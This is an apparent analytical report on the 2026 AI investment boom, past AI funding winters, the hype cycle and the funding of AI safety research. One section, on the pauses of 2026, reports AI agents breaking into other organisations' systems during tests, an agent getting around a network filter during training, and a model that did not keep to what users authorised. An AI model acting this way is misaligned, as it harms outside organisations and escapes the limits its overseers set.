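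Because companies fund this boom, a critical government report is unlikely to end it the way the ALPAC report helped end funding for machine translation. Governments can still make the boom more expensive. NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September for the first time in over three years, which increased the cost of borrowing to build data centres. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November after promising to regulate AI more strictly and slow data-centre construction.

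### Debt and circular financing

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, and the laboratory spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and owns part of the laboratory. The laboratory has real computers and may earn enough from them to justify the deal. But the sale is not evidence that anyone outside the two companies wants what the chips produce. If the laboratory fails, the chipmaker loses both a customer and its investment.

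AI suppliers now commonly fund their own customers, which critics call circular financing. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, owns shares in Anthropic and other companies that buy its products, and lends to some of them. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 13%, and both sell it computing power. When Anthropic listed its shares, it raised another $26 billion privately from investors including Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD.

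Customers and suppliers also invested in each other in the 1980s. General Motors, for example, took a minority stake in Teknowledge, whose expert systems it was buying. Today's arrangements more closely resemble those of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers money for their purchases and lost heavily when those customers failed.

Debt has grown quickly too. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, fifteen times its annualised revenue. It has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it doesn't need to find the rest immediately. But Oracle and other suppliers have based their own plans on OpenAI paying.

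### Is capability still rising?

AI models were still improving at about their recent pace in the autumn of 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which OpenAI's best model scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve. The best score on a standard set-up rose from 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026 to 62.7% in September.

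This differs from the late 1980s, when Jacob Schwartz of DARPA saw no new ideas in the field. Technical progress doesn't guarantee funding, though. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy met its error target in 1976, but DARPA still refused to pay for a successor. A better model can also disappoint commercially. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed OpenAI's flat revenue largely on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, its latest model.

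### The fall in AI shares

Investors began to lose confidence in October. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, but Alphabet missed analysts' forecasts and its shares fell almost 13%, the largest one-day drop in the company's history. On November 5, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies mostly in technology, fell 6.4%. Prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares had valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, but after that they discussed valuations of $1.2–1.3 trillion.

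Anthropic nevertheless raised $81.3 billion on November 19, a record for a stock-market listing, and its shares closed 17% above the offer price. The next day the Nasdaq index fell 5.28%, as The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) reported. The S&P 500, which covers large companies in every industry, finished 11.6% below its October 6 record, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis summarised in Fakti.bg's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* (2026). Nvidia, also in a leadership crisis, was down 48% from its peak, and Oracle was down 60% that year.

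Stocks soon recovered part of the loss. The S&P 500 ended November only 3.1% down for the month, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*. Anthropic's shares briefly fell below their offer price but were 45% above it by December 3. On December 4 prices dropped again after the report about OpenAI's revenue and another that Nvidia would probably delay a quarterly filing. Oracle's shares fell to their lowest price in more than three years, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). The S&P 500 was then about 7% below its record.

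Few cuts in research funding have followed the fall in share prices so far. OpenAI is seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after earlier wanting at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. Microsoft lowered its 2026 capital spending plan by $5 billion in October, but only because suppliers were late delivering capacity.

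### The case that a crash is likely

Dean Baker, an American economist who has long argued that AI is a bubble, believes the collapse has begun. *The AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026) argues that bubbles send money to the wrong places, so a crash does less damage the sooner it comes. James Mackintosh of the Wall Street Journal thinks a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers has burst, but that nobody can yet tell whether the same is happening to AI as a whole.

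The main argument for a crash is that revenue may not cover the cost of the equipment. If companies spend K on equipment that lasts L years, and investors want a yearly return of r, the equipment must earn roughly this much in its first year, before electricity and staff:

K/L + rK

If companies spend $730 billion in 2026, seek an 8% return and use the equipment for six years, they would need to earn about $180 billion a year from it. If the equipment lasts only three years, they would need about $300 billion a year. A similar budget in 2027 would require as much again. Some of the equipment has nothing to do with AI, so the true requirement is smaller.

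The useful life of an AI chip is therefore one of the main points in dispute. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that technology companies were overstating their profits by assuming an unrealistically long life for their chips. Companies can reply that older chips still have paying users, which is true while computing power is scarce, but a crash would end the shortage.

Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre companies could spend as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in. They would have to borrow or otherwise raise the difference, and falling share prices make that harder. If they then delayed data centres, chipmakers would lose orders and their shares would fall, making financing harder still. The European Central Bank has warned that AI-related debt is opaque, and that mutual commitments and shared ownership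 among AI companies and their suppliers make it more so.

### The case that a crash is unlikely

Optimists point out that the largest spenders are profitable companies with other businesses. Hank Smith of the investment firm Haverford Trust told NPR that he didn't expect them to go out of business as many internet companies did after 2000, though he thought AI could be out of favour with investors through 2027. BlackRock's research institute went further and recommended buying more American shares after the November fall, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). By then the S&P 500 cost about 17 times its companies' expected earnings, the lowest ratio since 2023.

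Demand is also strong. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48% in the third quarter, and Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Between May and July, before the fall in shares, PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies and found that 73% expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year and none planned a cut. By November, 52% of the fund managers in a Bank of America survey expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

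Cloud revenue is weaker evidence than it looks because some of it comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay partly with money from investors, including the cloud companies. Anthropic's sales are more persuasive because they come from thousands of businesses.

The International Monetary Fund's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, told Reuters in October 2025 that the AI boom might end in a bust like the one in 2000, but that a wider financial crisis was unlikely because companies were not paying for the boom with debt. His argument was reasonable at the time, but the bonds companies have issued since then have weakened it.

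Both sides could be partly right. Microsoft can pay for its data centres from its own operations and would survive a long slump. Oracle, OpenAI and the data-centre company CoreWeave depend much more on lenders and investors, so a crash would probably hit them first. Such a crash could end many projects without causing an AI winter.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies also paused some of their own work in 2026 because of safety incidents. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for completing tasks) for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured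 tests, and it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September on training, testing and other uses of its most capable models with tools such as web access. Press Trust of India traced the decision to September 20, when an agent got around a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected it with earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users authorised.

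These interruptions had almost the opposite cause from the earlier cuts. Schwartz cut DARPA's AI budget because he saw too little progress, while OpenAI stopped its work because its agents could break into other companies' systems. OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at the time, and Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by $10 billion in October. The companies also decided for themselves when to resume, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 by the end of November.

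The pauses may still have cost OpenAI money. Shelving GPT-6.1 left it without the new model it had planned for October, and its revenue growth stalled that autumn, although the Wall Street Journal's sources blamed the stall on GPT-6.2. A company that has promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars is less free to delay products and has more reason to end a pause early.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed this concern on the day the company went public. He promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and said it "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He made the promise when revenue was rising and about $79 billion in new money was on the way, and it would be much harder to keep during a crash.

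## Do demonstrations cause the surges, and disappointments the cuts?

Demonstrations have brought money into AI a few times, but some of the largest surges began without one. Disappointed sponsors made some of the cuts. Other cuts had little to do with AI's results, and sponsors often kept paying after researchers' forecasts had failed.

The table separates Britain from the United States in the 1970s because their sponsors acted for different reasons.

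| Episode | Demonstration | Spending rose | Spending fell | Critical report | Cut before the report? | Rival causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | January 1954 | From 1954, with some Navy money by 1953 | CIA money ended in 1963; little from any agency after 1966 | 1966 | Yes, in part | Rise: Cold War demand for Russian texts. Fall: plenty of cheap translators |
| 1970s, United States | None that clearly started the surge | From about 1963 | Early to mid-1970s | None | No report | Fall: opposition to military funding of universities, new managers at ARPA |
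| 1970s, Britain | None that clearly started the surge | 1960s | About 1973–74 | Written 1972, published 1973 | No, but the council already had doubts | Fall: tight budgets, the price of American computers |
| Expert systems | No single event; DEC's reported savings from XCON | From about 1981 | Sales from about 1986–87, DARPA's AI budget from late 1987 | None | No report | Rise: fear of Japan. Fall: cheap workstations, other military priorities |
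| Since 2012 | ImageNet 2012, AlphaGo 2016, ChatGPT 2022 | From about 2012 | No general fall by early December 2026 | None | No cut so far | Rise: rivalry between the US and China, growing revenue |

Only in Britain did the main cut clearly come after a critical report.

### When a demonstration brought money

A demonstration usually needs a sponsor first. The US Navy was already funding Frank Rosenblatt's laboratory when the Navy showed the perceptron to reporters in 1958. Google had owned DeepMind for two years when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and Microsoft had invested in OpenAI three years before ChatGPT. If spending grows after a demonstration, the cause may be the same optimism that led sponsors to fund it.

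In some cases there is better evidence of causation than the order of events. The Georgetown-IBM demonstration apparently led, through Dimitrij Panov's survey, to KGB funding for machine translation. The ImageNet winners' company had no products when Google bought it, so Google was paying almost entirely for the people and methods behind the winning result.

In 2023, private investment in AI as a whole fell, while investment in generative AI rose about eightfold. Low interest rates or general enthusiasm for AI should have raised both, so ChatGPT probably caused much of the difference. However, some of the increase may only reflect start-ups relabelling themselves as generative AI companies, and a few very large deals can dominate such totals.

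The evidence linking AlphaGo to China's 2017 AI plan is mostly that the plan came afterward, and a government that wants to lead in advanced technology has other reasons to write one.

### Demonstrations without money, and money without demonstrations

Researchers demonstrate systems so often that anyone looking back from a funding surge can usually find a demonstration shortly before it. Demonstrations that were not followed by new funding are easier to forget.

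SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for discussing toy blocks, caused such a stir in 1971 that the journal *Cognitive Psychology* gave it a whole issue the next year, but no funding surge followed. Textbooks reprinted its dialogue for decades, though Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the dialogue and that the program was never reliable even in its tiny world, as Haigh recounts in *Communications of the ACM*. Edinburgh's robot Freddy could assemble a toy car but still lost its funding. IBM's Deep Blue drew worldwide publicity when it beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but mentions of AI in books kept falling.

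The surge of government money in the 1980s had more to do with rivalry than with demonstrations. Japan's Fifth Generation project was a plan with a large budget, and Haigh argues that fear of Japan then drove government funding as fear of the Soviet Union had earlier. Feigenbaum called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future".

The same fear helped Cyc get funding. Cyc was Doug Lenat's attempt to write down enough everyday knowledge for a program to learn the rest by reading. Lenat estimated this would take about 2,000 person-years, so he could hardly demonstrate it before it was funded. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an industrial consortium that the US government backed to compete with Japan, sponsored the project. Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million, though those numbers may describe the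 whole consortium.

Military spending may also explain much of the earlier growth. In the 1950s, military agencies supplied about 80% of federal research and development money, according to Communications of the ACM. AI received a small part of what they spent on computing. Haigh calls the founders of AI "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a tiny fraction of an enormous flow of money. If he is right, AI funding would probably have grown in those years even if no one had demonstrated machine translation to reporters.

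### Did broken promises cause the cuts?

Funding often didn't fall when forecasts expired, as it should have if broken promises caused the cuts. Dostert's forecast for machine translation expired between 1957 and 1959, but Air Force spending on the field was still rising in 1959. Herbert Simon's twenty-year forecast of 1960 expired in 1980, as the expert-systems boom was starting. Keeping a promise did not guarantee support either. Carnegie Mellon delivered what it had promised with Harpy, its speech recognition system, and still lost support.

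Researchers in other parts of computing also made bold promises, but their fields had no comparable bust. Haigh notes that early forecasts for graphics, databases and communication by computer were too optimistic, but researchers eventually surpassed them. He also compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as ideas whose practicality was disputed, and university researchers helped turn both into products that start-ups sold. Database companies such as Oracle prospered because businesses everywhere could use the software, while expert systems were expensive to maintain. This suggests that the cost of using the product mattered more than the size of the promises.

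AI funding in South Korea kept rising during the American cuts, though researchers there worked with much the same technology. Disappointing technology alone therefore can't explain why American sponsors cut back. National budgets and priorities must have mattered too.

Disappointment caused some cuts, including Jacob Schwartz's at DARPA and probably those that followed the Lighthill report in Britain. But the report may itself have resulted partly from a decision to cut funding. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar's archival evidence of early guidance to Lighthill is consistent with Haigh's account but doesn't prove it.

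The only evidence that Lighthill's report also caused the American cuts, as many accounts claim, is that the cuts came after it. Congress had begun restricting military research for its own political reasons three years before Lighthill finished writing, and Haigh considers it unclear whether the report had any broad effect abroad.

### Haigh's case against a 1970s winter

Haigh thinks AI grew steadily through the 1970s. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, supposedly the worst of the AI winter, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART.

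He also has some evidence from publications. In Google's collection of scanned books, the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s, whereas its growth had stalled in the mid-1960s, the supposed golden age. He identified seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's main international conference in 1977, and two years later American researchers founded an independent AI association.

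He says much less about funding. He describes DARPA's stricter conditions and the transfer of basic research to the National Science Foundation, but gives no yearly totals for AI. He presents the membership and word counts only as a first step.

The best reply is that research money was concentrated in a few laboratories, while most SIGART members were elsewhere. ARPA was the dominant sponsor of AI in the 1960s, and by Haigh's own account most of its AI money went to MIT and Stanford. Cuts at a few laboratories could therefore have removed much of the field's research money without affecting most SIGART members, who had never received any of it. Haigh accepts that those laboratories would have felt a slowdown most. A summary of his interview with the podcast network TWiT describes a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

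The membership figures may also reflect the growth of computer science teaching. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 a decade later, a sixfold increase. SIGART's membership grew between five and six times from 1969 to 1978. This growth therefore doesn't show that AI was gaining on the rest of computer science, although a field in serious decline probably wouldn't have kept up.

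If an AI winter requires both funding and interest to fall, Haigh is probably right that the 1970s didn't have one, because interest clearly grew. But the cuts ended projects and damaged careers, especially in Britain, so there was a funding cycle. Haigh plausibly suggests that people remember the decade as a winter for everyone because researchers from the elite laboratories, who lost the most, were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs.

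### Promises that become requirements

Sociologists of expectations study what promises about technology do, whether or not they come true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promises matter most before a technology has shown any practical value, when its developers still need steady investment. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, introduced a collection of work on the subject. One of the co-authors, Harro van Lente, had earlier described how a promise can turn into a requirement:

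1. Researchers promise a future use for their work, which attracts attention and money.
2. Sponsors accept the promise and write it into their plans and contracts.
3. Researchers now have to deliver what they had presented as a possibility, and they organise their work around it.
4. Sponsors judge the field by whether it delivers.

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative is the best-documented AI example of the first three steps. Robert Cooper's promises of military applications helped him sell the programme. The self-driving vehicle then became a contract requirement, and the fear of failing in public affected how the contractor built it.

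The evidence for the last step is mixed. ALPAC fits it well, since the committee judged machine translation by the practical benefits that sponsors had been paying for. But DARPA held the speech programme to a stricter standard than the agreed targets, and Schwartz complained mainly about a lack of new ideas, not broken promises. New managers may judge a field by a standard that nobody mentioned when its researchers made their promises.

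Delay adds to Hans Moravec's explanation of why researchers keep promising too much, because the penalty for failure comes later and sometimes falls on other people. Promises can also attract money from sponsors who doubt them. A government that thinks a technology has only a small chance of working may still pay for it if a rival country is trying to build it.

The theory is less useful for explaining when cuts happen. Researchers in the Expectations Network, founded in 2002, observe that as fields such as stem cells and nanotechnology mature, the early hype often proves far out of proportion to the results. If that gap is normal, it can't by itself explain why sponsors abandon one field and keep funding another. Van Lente's *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* describes technical development as full of formal and informal forecasts. With so many forecasts to choose from, a historian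 can find a failed one before almost any cut.

### Tests of the hype cycle

The best-known version of the boom-and-bust story is the hype cycle, which Jackie Fenn of the research firm Gartner drew in 1995. Her curve shows expectations rising to a peak as a new technology sets off excitement, then falling into a "trough of disillusionment", after which practical use slowly grows. The hype cycle therefore includes a recovery, which the usual account of AI funding leaves out because it ends with the cut.

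Gartner places dozens of technologies on its hype cycle curve each year, so others can check what happened to them. In Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the investor Michael Mullany looked back at the 1995 chart. One entry, emergent computing, had disappeared from public view. Speech recognition had seemed almost mature but took decades longer to get there.

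Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's databases for technologies that had followed the hype cycle curve. They found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports and suggested keeping the idea of hype without necessarily keeping the model.

*Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, from The Economist's economics column, Free exchange, extends Mullany's work by following technologies through decades of Gartner charts and adding the column's own calculations. It estimates that perhaps a fifth went from innovation through excitement and disappointment to widespread use. Six in ten of those that fell into the trough never recovered.

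Together these estimates give a rough figure for how common a bust is. If 20% of all the technologies completed the cycle, and 40% of those that fell into the trough recovered, the share that fell into it was:

0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50

So about half had a bust. Cloud computing, for example, grew without one, while home 3D printing boomed and has not recovered from its bust. The share among all new technologies is probably lower, because Gartner tends to list ones people are already excited about.

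Gartner's placements are also its analysts' opinions, and they can change. Gartner moved some technologies to new positions on this year's AI chart (Gartner, 2026). Large companies use the charts when deciding what to invest in, so a placement may affect the spending it is supposed to describe.

AI fits the curve badly because it has had several peaks. A peak is also hard to recognise at the time. The Economist's columnist thought AI was losing its hype after shares in leading AI companies fell 10%, but the largest companies' spending on data centres has risen steeply since. A study described in Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* found that media attention to generative AI rose and fell while venture capital investment in it kept growing. That is evidence against a bust at the time of the study, though it doesn't rule out a later one.

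The Economist estimates that most technologies that fall into the trough stay there. Railways and the internet, which optimists sometimes cite to argue that AI would recover from a crash, are two of the best-known recoveries.

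## Who pays for AI safety research, and what made the money grow?

Philanthropists seem to pay for most AI safety research outside the AI companies. More than half of this funding in 2026 will probably come through one organisation, Coefficient Giving, whose commitments doubled in 2025 and are on course to almost triple in 2026. Its commitments grew as its staff came to expect very powerful AI sooner and a wave of new donors. Neither ChatGPT nor the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face explains most of that growth.

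### From small gifts to a billion dollars

In the 2000s a few private donors kept the field going. The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relied on donations that probably totaled less than $1 million in a typical year. The investor Peter Thiel was one of its main supporters.

The first large donation came in January 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks. That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects. Roughly $1.2 million of this came from Open Philanthropy, which was just starting to fund the field. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It renamed itself Coefficient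 Giving in November 2025.

Early totals are estimates, mostly by people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good. These estimates use different definitions, so the table shows the scale of the growth better than its exact pace.

| Year | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute research grants | About $7 million |
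| 2017 | All AI safety spending, estimated | About $9 million |
| 2019 | AI safety spending by effective altruists, estimated | About $40 million |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy's public AI safety grants | About $46 million |
| 2024 | Coefficient Giving: technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million |
| 2025 | The same | $351 million |
| 2026 | The same, expected | Over $1 billion |

The last three figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). "Fieldbuilding" means training people and starting organisations. Much of the apparent jump from 2023 to 2024 may reflect a change of definition. Technical safety research alone received $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

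Funding has grown recently. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, compared with about $336 million for all its public AI safety grants up to the end of 2024, though the earlier figure is based on a narrower count.

These are commitments, and grantees will spend much of the money later. Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI's $68 million grant covers three years, which averages about $23 million a year. Spending in 2026 will therefore be well below $1 billion.

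### Why outside tallies are lower

Coefficient Giving publishes a database of its grants. Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, added them up for its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1. Grants from the main AI fund in the database, Navigating Transformative AI, total $324.3 million for 2025, compared with the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reported. The fund's total for 2026 is $240.6 million.

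Most of this year's gap probably comes from large grants that aren't in the database yet. Manifund found three missing:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far;
- the $70 million or more for Redwood Research;
- $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

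Together they equal the total on the fund's public list for the year. Coefficient Giving also adds older grants late and sometimes changes their dates or categories. The listed 2025 total for a second fund, which covers opportunities across all catastrophic risks, fell from $97 million to $85 million within a few weeks this autumn.

Manifund's headline figure for 2025, $409 million, is higher than Coefficient Giving's own because it combines the two funds, so it isn't comparable with the $351 million.

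### The other funders

Several other organisations now give tens of millions of dollars a year. Longview Philanthropy directs most of its money through recommendations to rich donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit, and the Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is new to the field. The table below uses Manifund's figures but combines the four smallest funders.

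| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Estimate; no list of grants published |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target on a page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | An upper limit that includes other causes |
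| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | A target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million | First round, results unpublished |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Estimate |
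| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million | Mixed |
| **Total** | **$566 million** | **$1.85 billion** | |

On these numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply 54% in 2026. If we use Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million for 2025, its share that year was 69%.

The fall in Coefficient Giving's share is less certain than the rise in total funding, because the weakest estimates are all for other funders. If the OpenAI Foundation gave only the $130 million in grants it was finalising in June, and Longview and Macroscopic gave no more than in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share would be 66%, barely lower than the year before.

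Some money also appears in more than one row. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund's website. The known overlaps are small, and Manifund doesn't think such overlaps change the overall picture much.

The overlap among donors matters more. In 2026 Moskovitz became the second funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, paying for $29 million of the $63 million it recommended. He and Tallinn are also both funding Lightcone Commons, a new system of grant rounds. A researcher turned down by Coefficient Giving can apply to both of these, which have different reviewers, but part of their money also comes from Moskovitz.

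Coefficient Giving has tried to reduce its dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna. Other donors supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed in 2025, though these figures cover all its causes, including global health and farm animals. ARPA similarly dominated AI research funding in the 1960s.

### Government money

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. The institute tests models and advises ministers as well as doing research, so the money was not only for research.

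The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which gives research grants from a pool of more than £27 million. Besides the government, the pool's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several philanthropic funders. Nobody has published how much each one gave. In October 2026 Nvidia promised computing time, which it "valued at $250 million" over five years, to British researchers working on the safety of AI agents. That is $50 million a year at Nvidia's own valuation, but providing it may cost Nvidia a good deal less.

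American programmes have been small and sometimes relied on private donors too. The National Science Foundation announced $20 million for research on safe machine learning in 2023 and 2024, and Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of it. AI Forge, a newer programme run by DARPA and the NSF, pays universities to study interpretability, control and reliability. It works with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. Abstracts for its second round were due by November 6, 2026. Each award is worth about $1.5 million for one year, less than a hundredth of the grant to Resolution.

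These figures leave out government-funded academic work on making software reliable or explaining what a model does, some of which could also count as safety research.

### What companies spend on safety

AI companies do not generally publish what they spend on safety research. Outsiders can estimate it from the number of researchers, their salaries and a multiplier for other costs:

spending = researchers × average salary × 2

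This method gives roughly $32 million for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, in 2023, with a plausible range of $19–54 million. The estimate is probably too low because the multiplier comes from the accounts of non-profit laboratories, which use far less computing power than these companies.

The companies have grown much larger since then. Anthropic had fewer than 200 employees in that estimate and now has about 5,300, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL. If 5% of them worked on safety at a cost of $600,000 each, the company would be spending about $160 million a year, excluding computing costs. The 5% is only an assumption, but the calculation shows that one company's internal safety budget could exceed the budgets of most funders in the table.

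Computing costs are even harder to assign. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Some of that presumably paid for model testing and interpretability experiments, though part of the cost could equally count as product development. On the day Anthropic listed on the stock market, Dario Amodei promised that the company's talent would turn "even more so than it has already" to checking that its systems are safe, Hindustan Times reported. The promise doesn't commit Anthropic to any particular sum.

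Companies also give money to outsiders. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a joint fund of about $10 million in October 2023, which now seems to be winding down. In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That donation may affect safety, but it pays for political work rather than research.

### Where the donors' wealth comes from

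Moskovitz's money came first from Facebook, now Meta, and he also co-founded the software company Asana. He and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that in 2025 they moved that stake to a non-profit, which they haven't named, so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced a similar rule for AI and biosecurity companies it invests in. By default it will donate its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants stay independent of any financial interest in those companies.

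Cryptocurrency paid for much of an earlier rise. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million at the time, and MIRI received $15.6 million from an anonymous holder and about $4 million from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. The FTX Future Fund, funded by a cryptocurrency exchange, gave AI safety projects roughly $32 million between February and August 2022, shortly before the exchange failed. These gifts came when cryptocurrency prices were high or had only recently fallen, so they can be explained without pointing to a new AI system.

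The newest money comes from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. Little of this has reached safety researchers. By late September 2026, the foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. Its AI programme also covers biological and cyber defences and AI's effect on young people, so even the $250 million in the table overstates its support for safety research.

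Anthropic could become a larger source. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three separate promises:

- **The company.** Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total, into a Public Benefit Fund. It may add another 2% each time its value rises by half above a baseline, reportedly the offer price.
- **The employees.** About half of them have joined a donation programme. They have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, and the company matches each pledged share with either one or three more, depending on how long the employee has worked there.
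- **The founders.** All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

The founders own about 1.7 billion shares, based on the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The 80% they have pledged to give away was worth about $80 billion at the last private valuation in October (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). It was worth $113 billion at the offer price of $83 and about $164 billion on December 3, when the shares traded near $120. Each one-dollar move in Anthropic's share price changes the combined value of the founders' pledge and the company's fund by $2.2 billion, which is more than all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

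None of the three promises guarantees any money for safety research. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The company owns its fund outright, so the fund doesn't have to pay out a minimum each year as a foundation does. Most employees cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until next spring, and the founders may have to hold some of theirs until November 2027. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which give the tax benefit immediately but set no deadline for passing the money to charities.

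Even so, a small share of this money could greatly expand the field. At $95 a share, the employees' pledges and the company's matches were worth about $76 billion. If charities received that evenly over ten years and a tenth went to AI safety, the field would get about $760 million a year. Both assumptions are guesses, but many Anthropic employees have links to effective altruism, which has long treated AI risk as a priority.

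### What made the money grow?

Arguments seem to have influenced funders more than demonstrations did in 2015. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the year before, warned that machines much cleverer than people might escape human control, and Musk had praised it publicly. AlphaGo did not beat Lee Sedol until 2016. Coefficient Giving says it started funding the field seven years before ChatGPT was released.

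Philanthropic funding for AI safety did not clearly surge in 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT's release. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total was $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported individual researchers, stayed at $5–6 million a year through 2024. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, later said its technical safety team had a slow start in 2024. FTX's recent failure and Open Philanthropy's shortage of people to assess grants may have hidden any effect ChatGPT had.

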